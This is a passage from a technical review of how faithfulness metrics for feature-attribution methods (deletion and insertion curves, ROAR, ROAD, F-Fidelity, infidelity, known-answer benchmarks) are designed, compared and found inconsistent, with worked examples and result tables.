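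All the attributions computed for this example rank x1 first, so they all score 2 on deletion and 3 on insertion. Infidelity can distinguish (5, 3) from (8, 6), but the deletion and insertion curves can't because they depend only on the ranking.

The replacement value also matters. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image because a classifier may label an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

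They applied both tests on ImageNet to methods with and without a surrogate, and every cell of the table has a value:

| Method | ResNet-50: deletion | Insertion | VGG-16: deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

The two scores agree here, but they can rank maps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which presents another perturbation method, argues for deletion because its first steps stay close to the original image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from the original. According to the paper, sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion, which would explain RISE's strong insertion scores.

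### Faithfulness correlation

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined a test that uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The researcher fixes a subset size, draws random subsets of that many features and replaces each subset with baseline values. The faithfulness correlation is the Pearson correlation, across subsets S, between the sum of the attributions in S and the resulting fall in the output:

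corr( Σ φᵢ over i in S, f(x) − f(x with S at the baseline) ).

Removing two features one at a time gives only two points, which always lie on a line. Suppose the worked example has a third feature that the model does not use. Removing each feature on its own lowers the output by 8, 6 and 0. Occlusion gives (8, 6, 0), which has a correlation of 1 with these drops. Integrated Gradients gives (5, 3, 0) and RISE gives (5, 4, 2.5), and both have a correlation of 0.99. Their scores are the same because each RISE attribution is half the Integrated Gradients attribution, plus 2.5, and correlation does not depend on scale or offset.

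If the test removes two features at a time, the output falls by 8 for x1 and x2, 8 for x1 and x3, and 6 for x2 and x3. Integrated Gradients and RISE now score 0.80 and occlusion scores 0.69, because occlusion counts the shared 6 twice. A faithfulness correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the subset size.

*DeepFaith* (2025) reports scores on ten faithfulness tests for every method it compares, including LIME, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. For one multilayer perceptron, the existing methods' faithfulness correlations range only from 0.142 to 0.186. The paper's own explainer reaches 0.961, but it was trained to optimise a correlation loss.

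### The objection that the changed inputs are unnatural

Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected that altered images are unlike any in the training data, which alone may lower the output.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with a constant colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the images was still there. The original network failed mainly because it had never seen such inputs.

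The problem is more serious because it doesn't affect every method's score equally. Hooker and colleagues showed with artificial data that it can make a bad ranking look good. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information about the label, and the worst possible ranking put those 4 last. Removing features in that order still lowered the model's accuracy quickly, as if the ranking had been informative.

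### ROAR: retrain the model

Hooker and colleagues' remedy was ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

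A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better attribution method. On the artificial data, ROAR identified the worst ranking because accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and removal of the four informative ones began.

On three large image datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels, and usually worse. SmoothGrad also did worse than the random ranking. Two of its variants did clearly better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. The first three methods had appeared to work when the researchers skipped the retraining.

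ROAR takes a lot of computation. The study needed 2,700 training runs because it trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, including some that kept the top pixels instead of removing them. ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it can't evaluate a single explanation.

A deeper difficulty is that the retrained network isn't the one the attribution explains. Suppose two features are exact copies and the original model uses only the first. A correct attribution gives the first feature all the credit, but after the test removes that feature, a retrained model can use the copy and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide an effect until the test has removed every copy, and they measure several levels of removal partly for this reason. They argue that when accuracy drops, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original model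 too. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common form because it changes the model as well as the input.

### ROAD: fill in the gaps less conspicuously

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in ROAR. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, and ROAR paints over it with a constant colour. A retrained network can then predict the answer from the patch's position. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good attribution a bad score.

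Rong and colleagues describe this leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the image after filling in. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second term is the class information in the mask's shape. The third term cancels the second only if the filled-in image hides the mask. When all removed pixels have the same colour, a network can recover the mask exactly, so the third term is zero and all the class information in the mask's shape is included in the total.

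The leak was large on CIFAR-10. A network trained only on the masks, with no pixel values, identified the class with almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network given the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all the unknown values together. ROAD then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the averaging.

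Rong and colleagues tested ROAD on eight versions of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They ranked the methods by removing the most important pixels first, then again by removing the least important first. A consistent test should give similar rankings. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | ROAD's filling-in |
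|---|---|---|
| Two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of its group in one removal order and the best in the other. With ROAD's filling-in, it was the best in both. ROAD omits retraining because it no longer changed the rankings much. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with over an hour with ROAR.

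A correlation of about 0.6 still leaves a good deal of disagreement. Rong and colleagues suggest that some of it may be legitimate, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than at ranking relevant ones. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in both ROAR and ROAD related to how blurry the attribution maps are.

### Estimating the damage instead of preventing it

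Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, keep the original network and estimate how much of the accuracy loss could come from the strangeness of the masked images. Removing the least important pixels first should destroy little useful information, so the accuracy lost in that order is a rough upper limit on the loss caused by strangeness. Removing the most important pixels first produces masks of a different shape, which may do a different amount of damage. To correct for this, Brocki and Chung also apply masks made for other, randomly chosen images. Those masks don't depend on which pixels matter in the image being tested, so any difference between the two orders must come from the masks' shapes.

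Suppose that removing the top pixels lowers accuracy by 50 points, removing the bottom pixels lowers it by 10, and borrowed masks lower it equally in both orders. Then the strangeness of the altered images explains at most 10 of the 50 points, so lost information explains at least 40.

When the test removed pixels from ImageNet images by blurring them, the margins were small enough to rank the methods. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared all beat a random ranking, and SmoothGrad did best when up to 20% of the pixels were removed. In ROAR, the first three had done no better than random on the same dataset and type of network. The two studies removed pixels differently, and only one retrained the network, so the conflict doesn't show which is right. Whether a method beats a random ranking can therefore depend on how researchers deal with unnatural inputs.

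### F-Fidelity: fine-tune once and remove less

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) combines two remedies. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, by default up to 10% of the input. The random masks don't depend on any explanation, so they can't leak the class as ROAR's do, and one fine-tuned copy works for every method being compared.

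The test then removes a random half of the features that an explanation marks as important, but never more than 10% of the whole input, so the altered inputs resemble those used in fine-tuning. If an explanation marks 100 of an image's 1,000 pixels, the test removes 50 of them. If it marks 400, the test removes 100 instead of 200 because of the limit. The test repeats the random draw 50 times and averages the drop in accuracy. A second score measures the drop when the test removes features that the explanation marks as unimportant, and here a smaller drop is better.

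Zheng and colleagues checked the test on explanations whose true order they knew. They made these by replacing part of an established method's output with random noise, usually 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. More noise should make an explanation worse, so a sound test should rank the six versions by their noise. The table shows the rank correlation between the true order and the order each test produced when it removed important features. The signs are set so that 1 means perfect recovery and −1 means a complete reversal. "Plain removal" removes every marked feature from the original model's input. R-Fidelity, an earlier test, removes a random share of those features but doesn't fine-tune the model.

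| Data and model | Starting explanation | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
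| Tiny ImageNet, transformer | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST2 film reviews, transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BoolQ yes/no questions, transformer | Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR ranked the explanations almost backwards, so that noisier maps looked more faithful. F-Fidelity did much better but recovered the order only partly. In the other image results, R-Fidelity matched F-Fidelity, which suggests that most of the gain comes from removing less. Fine-tuning made a clearer difference on sensor data from a boiler, where the correlation rose from 0.53 for R-Fidelity to 0.86 for F-Fidelity when the tests removed unimportant features. On the image data, all four tests recovered the order perfectly when they removed unimportant features.

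The text models were less sensitive to missing input. With a random 10% of the input missing, the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 73.2% to 41.8%, while the fine-tuned copy's stayed at 73.0%. The accuracy of the transformer for film reviews fell only from 80.9% to 73.3%. Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring this sensitivity first and using plain removal if the model stays accurate when features are missing. Their transformers were small, with six attention layers for images and two or four for text, so the results may not apply to large language models.

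The experiment has two other limits. It tests whether F-Fidelity can detect noise added to one method's map, which is easier than deciding between LIME and Integrated Gradients. The fine-tuned copy also isn't quite the model that the attribution explains. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning lowered the image transformer's accuracy on complete images from 50.3% to 46.9%. F-Fidelity changes the model less than ROAR does, so the objection is weaker but still applies.

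### Directed Prediction Change: account for direction

The plain gradient raises a different problem, which more natural inputs wouldn't solve. In *The Directed Prediction Change* (November 2025), Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues examined what they call the Guided Perturbation Experiment. It replaces features with their baseline values in ranked order and records the change in the output at each step, called the Prediction Change. The summary score is the area between the curves for the two removal orders, with early steps weighted more heavily.

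For example, the model f = 2·x1 + x2 at the input (−1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), has the gradient (2, 1), which describes the model perfectly. The gradient ranks x1 first, but replacing x1 with its baseline value raises x1 from −1 to 0, which raises the output by 2. Only a fall in output counts as success in this test, so the gradient gets a low score. Gradient × Input gives (−2, 1) and ranks x2 first. It gets the best possible score because replacing x2 lowers the output by 1.

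The test therefore suits attributions that compare the input with a baseline. Iselborn and colleagues prove that a method gets the best possible score if its attributions for every set of features add up to the effect of replacing that set. Integrated Gradients meets this condition for linear models. In their experiments with linear models, the plain gradient scored little better than random numbers.

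Directed Prediction Change multiplies each change in the output by the sign of the attribution and the sign of the change in the feature. A step counts in an explanation's favour when the output moves in the direction the attribution predicts. In the example, the gradient for x1 is positive, x1 increases and the output rises, so the first step counts as +2. Replacing x2 counts as +1, and the gradient's ranking is now correct.

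This corrects for direction but not for distance from the baseline. If x1 were −0.1 instead of −1, replacing it would change the output by only 0.2, and the gradient's top feature would again look unimportant. Iselborn and colleagues standardised their features, which puts them on a common scale, but a value can still lie close to the baseline.

They compared 4,744 configurations of seven explanation methods on credit records and photographs of skin lesions, using a linear model and a neural network for each dataset. On the linear models, the new score ranked the plain gradient well above the other methods. Integrated Gradients also scored higher without its final multiplication by the input, when its result is an average slope. The effect was weaker on images.

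The main practical gain is speed. Infidelity uses random perturbations, and on the skin images it needed 640 per explanation for reasonably stable values. Directed Prediction Change needs 40 runs of the model, 20 in each removal order, and gives the same result every time. The median evaluation time fell from 5,714 to 577 seconds, a speed-up of 9.91 times, while the mean speed-up was 8.30. The same runs also provide the ordinary Prediction Change, so researchers can score both kinds of attribution without running the model again.

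Iselborn and colleagues say that the new score measures the same property as infidelity with small, local perturbations, but the evidence is mixed. Because lower infidelity is better, a negative rank correlation means that the two scores agree. Without LIME, the correlations on credit data were −0.71 for the linear model and −0.42 for the network, and on images they were −0.57 and −0.42. Among LIME's configurations, they were −0.83 and 0.70 on credit data, and −0.07 and −0.64 on images, so for the credit network the two scores tended to rank LIME's settings in opposite orders. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to outliers and to infidelity values too close together to rank reliably.

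With 20 steps, each replacement changes about 2,500 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. The method adds up their attributions and their changes before taking the signs, so values with opposite signs can cancel. It also replaces features with a fixed baseline without changing the model, so the objection about unnatural inputs still applies to its scores.

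## Whether the shared tests are neutral and accurate

A removal test can score any attribution, but the comparison is unfair if the test favors some methods for reasons unrelated to the model. The score is also useless unless better attributions get better scores. Researchers have examined neutrality by running the same methods through several tests, and accuracy by looking for models whose correct explanation is already known.

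### Zeroing and noise favour different methods

Han and colleagues compared seven methods on 100 randomly chosen test records. For each record, they changed the k features that each method ranked lowest and recorded the absolute change in the model's output. A small change in output means the method correctly identified unimportant features. In one version of the test, they set these features to zero. In the other, they added Gaussian noise to them and averaged the results. The table shows which methods did best in each version, for a network that predicts life expectancy.

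| | Perturbation methods | Backpropagation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Best when features were set to zero | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input |
| Best when features received noise | none tested | SmoothGrad, plain gradient |

Han and colleagues found the same pattern on their second dataset, with other models, and when they changed the highest-ranked features instead. The methods split by the kind of change that each one uses or implies, not by whether it relies on backpropagation or perturbation, since two of the four backpropagation methods did best alongside LIME. The empty cell would probably contain C-LIME, which agrees with SmoothGrad in expectation.

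Two tests can rank the same features differently, even for a linear model. Let f = 3·x1 + x2 at the input (0.1, 0.9). Setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 0.3, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 0.9, so x2 matters more under this test. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the output by about 0.3 through x1 and 0.1 through x2, so x1 matters more under that test. The gradient, (3, 1), matches the ranking from the noise test, while Gradient × Input, (0.3, 0.9), matches the ranking from setting features to zero. Each method gets the other test's ranking wrong, although both describe the model exactly.

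The networks in the experiment may have been close to linear. On the life-expectancy data, the network's mean squared error was 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, not far below the linear regression's 9.8 × 10⁻⁵. On the credit data, the networks were 75% accurate and the logistic regression 74%. If the networks were nearly linear, the arithmetic above explains most of the split. On a strongly nonlinear model, methods within each group could also differ from one another. The experiment used no image data and did not test Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT or LRP.

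### Scale and the amount removed

Some unfairness comes from differences in the size of the attribution scores and can be corrected. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) multiplies each attribution map by the constant that gives it the lowest infidelity, so that the result reflects the pattern of the scores and not their size.

This correction changes the result for the worked example f = x1 + x1·x2. Over the three removals, Gradient × Input had an infidelity of 12 and Integrated Gradients had 6. Multiplying the Gradient × Input scores by their best constant, 0.72, lowers the infidelity to 4.05, and multiplying the Integrated Gradients scores by theirs, 1.24, lowers it to 4.04. Nearly all of the advantage of Integrated Gradients on this test therefore came from the size of its scores. The correction is appropriate if users will only compare features, but not if they will read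 the sizes literally.

Even with rescaling, *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* limits its results to one way of changing images, because every distribution of changes introduces its own bias.

Some tests for language models remove information from each word in proportion to its score, so a method that gives many words high scores removes more of the text than one that gives only a few words high scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that such tests may unfairly penalise some methods for this difference. It proposes adjusting the scores for the amount of information each method is expected to remove.

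### Rankings also change with the metric

A larger comparison, *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), applied ten backpropagation methods and occlusion to three image networks, using ImageNet and ten collections of medical images. The table gives part of the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, taken from the paper's supplement, with each method's rank among the eleven in brackets. Guided IG is a variant of Integrated Gradients that chooses its path by the size of the gradients.

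| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | PIC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 (1) | 0.165 (11) | 0.724 (1) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 (2) | 0.083 (9) | 0.621 (3) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 (6) | 0.055 (3) | 0.422 (7) |
| Guided IG | 0.279 (7) | 0.038 (1) | 0.401 (10) |
| Occlusion | 0.248 (9) | 0.073 (7) | 0.624 (2) |

Grad-CAM was the best method on insertion and the worst on deletion. Across all eleven methods, the rank correlation between the two tests is −0.15, so a method's rank on one barely predicts its rank on the other. Grad-CAM produces broad, coarse maps, which fits the earlier observation that insertion favours spread-out maps and deletion favours sharp ones.

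The Performance Information Curve (PIC) is like the insertion test, but it plots the model's confidence against the amount of information restored instead of the number of pixels. Occlusion ranks ninth on insertion and second on PIC, so two tests that restore important regions can still rank the same method very differently.

Some of this benchmark's results need caution. The supplement prints identical values for PIC and for a companion score that counts correct classifications, so one of the two columns is probably a copy of the other. The published average ranks include both columns, and they also differ between the main paper and the supplement. For example, Grad-CAM's average rank for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is 2.67 in one and 4.50 in the other. The separate insertion and deletion scores don't have these problems.

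The infidelity scores are less useful. Kowsar and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it, which removes the signs and units that infidelity depends on. All eleven methods scored between 0.075 and 0.090 with ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Rankings also changed with the data. On images of blood cells, Grad-CAM had the lowest insertion score, 0.099. A version of Integrated Gradients that follows randomly chosen directions came second with 0.214, even though Kowsar and colleagues had included it as a lower bound. Either random directions suit these images unusually well, or the insertion test gives high scores to poor attributions on them.

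The benchmark shows that the choice of test can reverse the ranking of backpropagation methods. It includes only one perturbation method, so it can't show whether the tests favour perturbation or backpropagation methods.

Some researchers now plan for this. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates its methods with two kinds of perturbation and measures how much the choice affects the scores. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) treats removal tests as complementary evidence because the replacement values, the regions and the order of removal can all change the result.

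### What would settle the question of neutrality

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that, for a nonlinear model, no explanation can do well under every kind of change, so no single test can be neutral across all of them. The narrower question of whether the tests disadvantage backpropagation can be partly answered by logic alone. In the worked example, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP both return (5, 3), so any removal test must give them the same score, even though only Integrated Gradients uses backpropagation.

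The shared tests could still be indirectly biased against backpropagation if its attributions tend to differ in form from those of other methods. On images, for example, gradients give each pixel its own score, while LIME gives one score to a whole patch. An experiment could remove this difference by averaging every map over the same patches, then test methods from both families on a large image network, once with removal and once with noise.

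If Integrated Gradients and LIME both did well under removal, and SmoothGrad and C-LIME both did well under noise, the kind of change would explain the rankings. If the backpropagation methods instead did well or badly together under each kind of change, the family of method would matter. Han and colleagues' result suggests the first outcome, but only for small networks and tabular data.

### How consistent the scores are

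A neutral test can still be inaccurate. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) distinguished a metric's validity (whether it measures what it should) from its reliability (whether it gives consistent results). They couldn't test validity without correct explanations to compare with. But an unreliable metric can't be valid, so they used statistics from psychology to test whether each metric ranked the explanation methods consistently across images.

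They applied four backpropagation-based methods to one network trained on CIFAR-10, using all 10,000 test images. The methods were the absolute gradient, Gradient × Input, Deep SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. The baseline was an edge detector, which ignores the network.

Two of the metrics average the fall in the network's output as pixels are removed, one starting with the most relevant pixels and the other with the least relevant. The third measures the correlation between each pixel's score and the fall in output when only that pixel is changed. Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with either the dataset's mean colour or random colours.

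They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The table gives alpha for the four methods without the edge detector. The first two rows cover the removal of 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image.

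| Metric | Mean colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48, partly because the images agreed more about its position than about the others'.

The metrics may still be accurate despite low agreement between images, because one method may really explain a frog better and another a truck. The average over 10,000 images was also very precise. The result mainly warns against using an average to decide which method to trust for a single new image.

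More seriously, the ranking of methods changed with the replacement colour and the order in which pixels were replaced. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, Gradient × Input ranked highest with the mean colour and Deep SHAP with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the ranking reversed, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition ranked highest. A metric that ranks an edge detector above three methods that examine the network is measuring something besides faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that maps like the edge detector's give low scores to large areas of even colour, and that filling those areas with the mean colour removes little information.

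Another problem is that the scores from the two removal orders were positively correlated across images for every method, with a correlation of 0.77 for Deep SHAP. If both scores tracked the quality of the map, the correlation should be negative, because a large fall in the output is a good result when the most relevant pixels are removed first and a bad one when the least relevant are removed first. The positive correlation suggests that the scores largely reflect how easily any removal disturbs the network's prediction for that image.

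Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration from one model and task, not a general conclusion. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) builds on these results by changing the network's training to make the rankings more consistent. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses two of the reliability checks and repeats the warning that a reliable metric need not be valid.

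A more direct check is to score an attribution known to be wrong. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately incorrect attribution that beat leading methods on existing metrics. Its inventors also proposed a new metric that gives it a poor score. Fake-CAM's results show that some metrics can give a bad map a high score, but not how often they misrank the maps that researchers would seriously consider using.

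### Decision trees as an answer key

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) wanted a model whose correct explanation is available, so they used decision trees. A decision tree makes each prediction through a visible series of tests, here on single pixels. The explanation marks the pixels tested on the way to a prediction and scores each by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels are at that test. They regarded this explanation as perfect, so a sound metric should give it a perfect score.

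They used two sets of 52,000 artificial images, training one tree on 50,000 images from each set and testing the metrics on the other 2,000. The images in both sets show circles, squares and crosses, and the label is a number calculated from how many of each appear. The first set has black backgrounds, so an image with part of it blacked out still looks like the training data. The second has textured backgrounds, so the same change looks unnatural.

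| Metric | Value treated as perfect | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness estimate (one region at a time) | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation (average fall in output) | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report in their abstract that the best metric deviated from the perfect value by 30%, but in their tables the best score falls 21% short of that value on black backgrounds and 51% short on textured ones. They conclude that the metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

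That conclusion depends on the answer key, and impurity is a doubtful choice. Suppose a tree first tests pixel A and returns 10 if A is off. If A is on, it tests pixel B and returns 10 if B is on and 0 if B is off. Half of the training images have A on, and a tenth of those have B on. Variance is a natural measure of impurity for numerical labels, and it is 24.75 at the test of A and 9 at the test of B. The explanation therefore ranks A above B.

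In an image with both pixels on, switching A off leaves the output at 10, while switching B off lowers it to 0. B matters more here, so a removal test would be right to give the "perfect" explanation a lower score. Impurity measures how useful a split was across the training data, which can differ from the split's effect on one prediction.

The target values are also doubtful. Region perturbation measures an average fall in the output, so its best possible value depends on the tree and the image and may not be 1. Infidelity requires attributions in units of output. Impurity scores are not in those units, so even a correct ranking could produce a very large infidelity.

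The contrast between the two datasets is stronger evidence. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built both sets of explanations in the same way, yet the faithfulness correlation fell from 0.787 to 0.298 when the backgrounds became textured. This drop fits the objection about unnatural inputs, but the results for region perturbation didn't get worse. The two trees also differ, and blacking out a background pixel changes nothing in the first dataset but usually changes something in the second.

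The design can't include backpropagation methods, because decision trees have no useful gradient. The study tests the metrics on one kind of explanation, so it provides no evidence about whether they would rank LIME and Integrated Gradients correctly.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of ten metrics that also found none perfect. Pixel Flipping, which changes pixels in order of relevance, ranked best. But Tomsett and colleagues had found a closely related test unreliable, so evaluations of metrics can disagree, as the metrics themselves do.

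### Error or a different claim

Shanklin and colleagues reply to both studies by distinguishing three reasons why metrics might disagree: researchers may have different ideas of what faithfulness is, they may turn the same idea into different precise claims, or they may agree on the claim but measure it with error. They argue that the second reason best explains the disagreement among the eight tests they examined. Better measurement wouldn't remove this disagreement, because the tests measure different properties of an explanation.

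Two tests can each measure their claim without error and still rank the same explanations differently. For example, let f = 6·max(x1, x2) + 3·x3, with all three features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, so the output is 9. One explanation names x1 as the important feature, and another names x3. A test of sufficiency keeps only the named feature, which gives 6 for x1 and 3 for x3, so x1 scores higher. A test of necessity removes the named feature. Removing x1 leaves the output at 9, because x2 takes its place, while removing x3 lowers it to 6, so x3 scores higher.

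This reply weakens the argument that metrics are unreliable because they disagree. It also explains why an explanation can be perfect for one purpose and get a middling score on a metric built for another. However, it doesn't account for everything Tomsett and colleagues found. Replacing pixels with the mean colour and replacing them with random colours are two ways of removing the same pixels to test the same claim, yet the choice between them changed the ranking. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement value is part of the claim being tested or part of how it is measured.

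### Networks built to have a known answer

Hand-built neural networks have gradients, so they avoid the main limitation of decision trees. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks so that each behaves in one known way, then compared attributions with the expected answer on 1,000 inputs per task. The table gives the mean squared error for six methods, averaged over five trials. "LIME" is the version that uses ordinary linear regression.

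| Behaviour | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Gradient × Input | LIME | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| A value of zero carries meaning | 0.000 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
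| Logical AND | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 0.064 | 0.355 | 0.010 |
| Logical OR | 0.000 | 0.000 | 3.287 | 0.064 | 0.352 | 0.010 |

Neither family of methods does best on all six behaviours. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT match the expected answer on five of them. Shapley sampling does best when one feature cancels another, because the cancellation pushes the network's internal gradients to zero and a backward pass then gives those features zero attribution. Gradient × Input fails badly when a value of zero carries meaning, because multiplying by an input of zero always gives zero.

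KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same values, but on logical AND their errors were 0.355 and 0.010, respectively. KernelSHAP's linear surrogate therefore can't explain its results, although Lee and colleagues suggest that LIME and KernelSHAP struggle because they fit linear surrogates to nonlinear models. Too few samples or a different setting is a more likely cause of KernelSHAP's error.

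The benchmark can also expose faulty software. In another task, some features had no effect on the predicted class, yet DeepLIFT's error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the Captum library applied in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to zero. A removal test alone would have given a poor score without showing whether the method, the code or the test was at fault.

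But the known answers also depend on a choice, because Lee and colleagues derived them by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero. In the row where one feature sets another's weight, Integrated Gradients matched the answer exactly and Shapley sampling didn't, although both methods satisfy completeness. Shapley sampling's error may reflect a different convention for sharing credit.

A test on language avoids this by training a known dependence into the model. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, so a good attribution should concentrate on that word. In the version that responded most reliably, removing one word at a time scored a perfect 1.000, Shapley sampling 0.669, LIME 0.367, KernelSHAP 0.135 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. The order was the same in a second version, but the best score was only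 0.078.

Integrated Gradients may do badly because its path passes through points between words, and those points have no meaning in text. The task also suits single-word removal especially well because one word controls the response.

### What would settle the question of accuracy

*XAI-Units* tests explanation methods, but the open question is about the metrics. Researchers could combine the two kinds of study by taking a network whose dependence on its inputs is known, constructing the correct attribution and several wrong ones, and checking whether each metric ranks the correct one first. The F-Fidelity experiment came close to this, but it compared maps with more and less added noise and had no independently known answer.

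How much a test reveals depends on the network used. For a linear function, any correct complete attribution has an infidelity of zero and a faithfulness correlation of 1 if the test uses the same baseline, so the perfect scores follow from algebra. Networks with interacting features have no single undisputed attribution. A trained network with a planted trigger is more informative because the researchers know what it depends on, and it can still respond badly to unnatural inputs.

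The wrong attributions should include an edge detector's map and Fake-CAM, as well as maps from both families that miss the trigger. A metric that ranked the correct attribution first across several networks and replacement values would have passed a test of validity. If it ranked the edge detector's map above the correct attribution, or if its ranking changed with the replacement colour, no argument about differing claims would justify that use. Even a metric that passed might not be valid for ordinary networks, because Tomsett and colleagues built simple models with known maps early in their work and found that the results didn't carry over to more complex ones.

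## How missing and mismatched scores mislead, and how to report them

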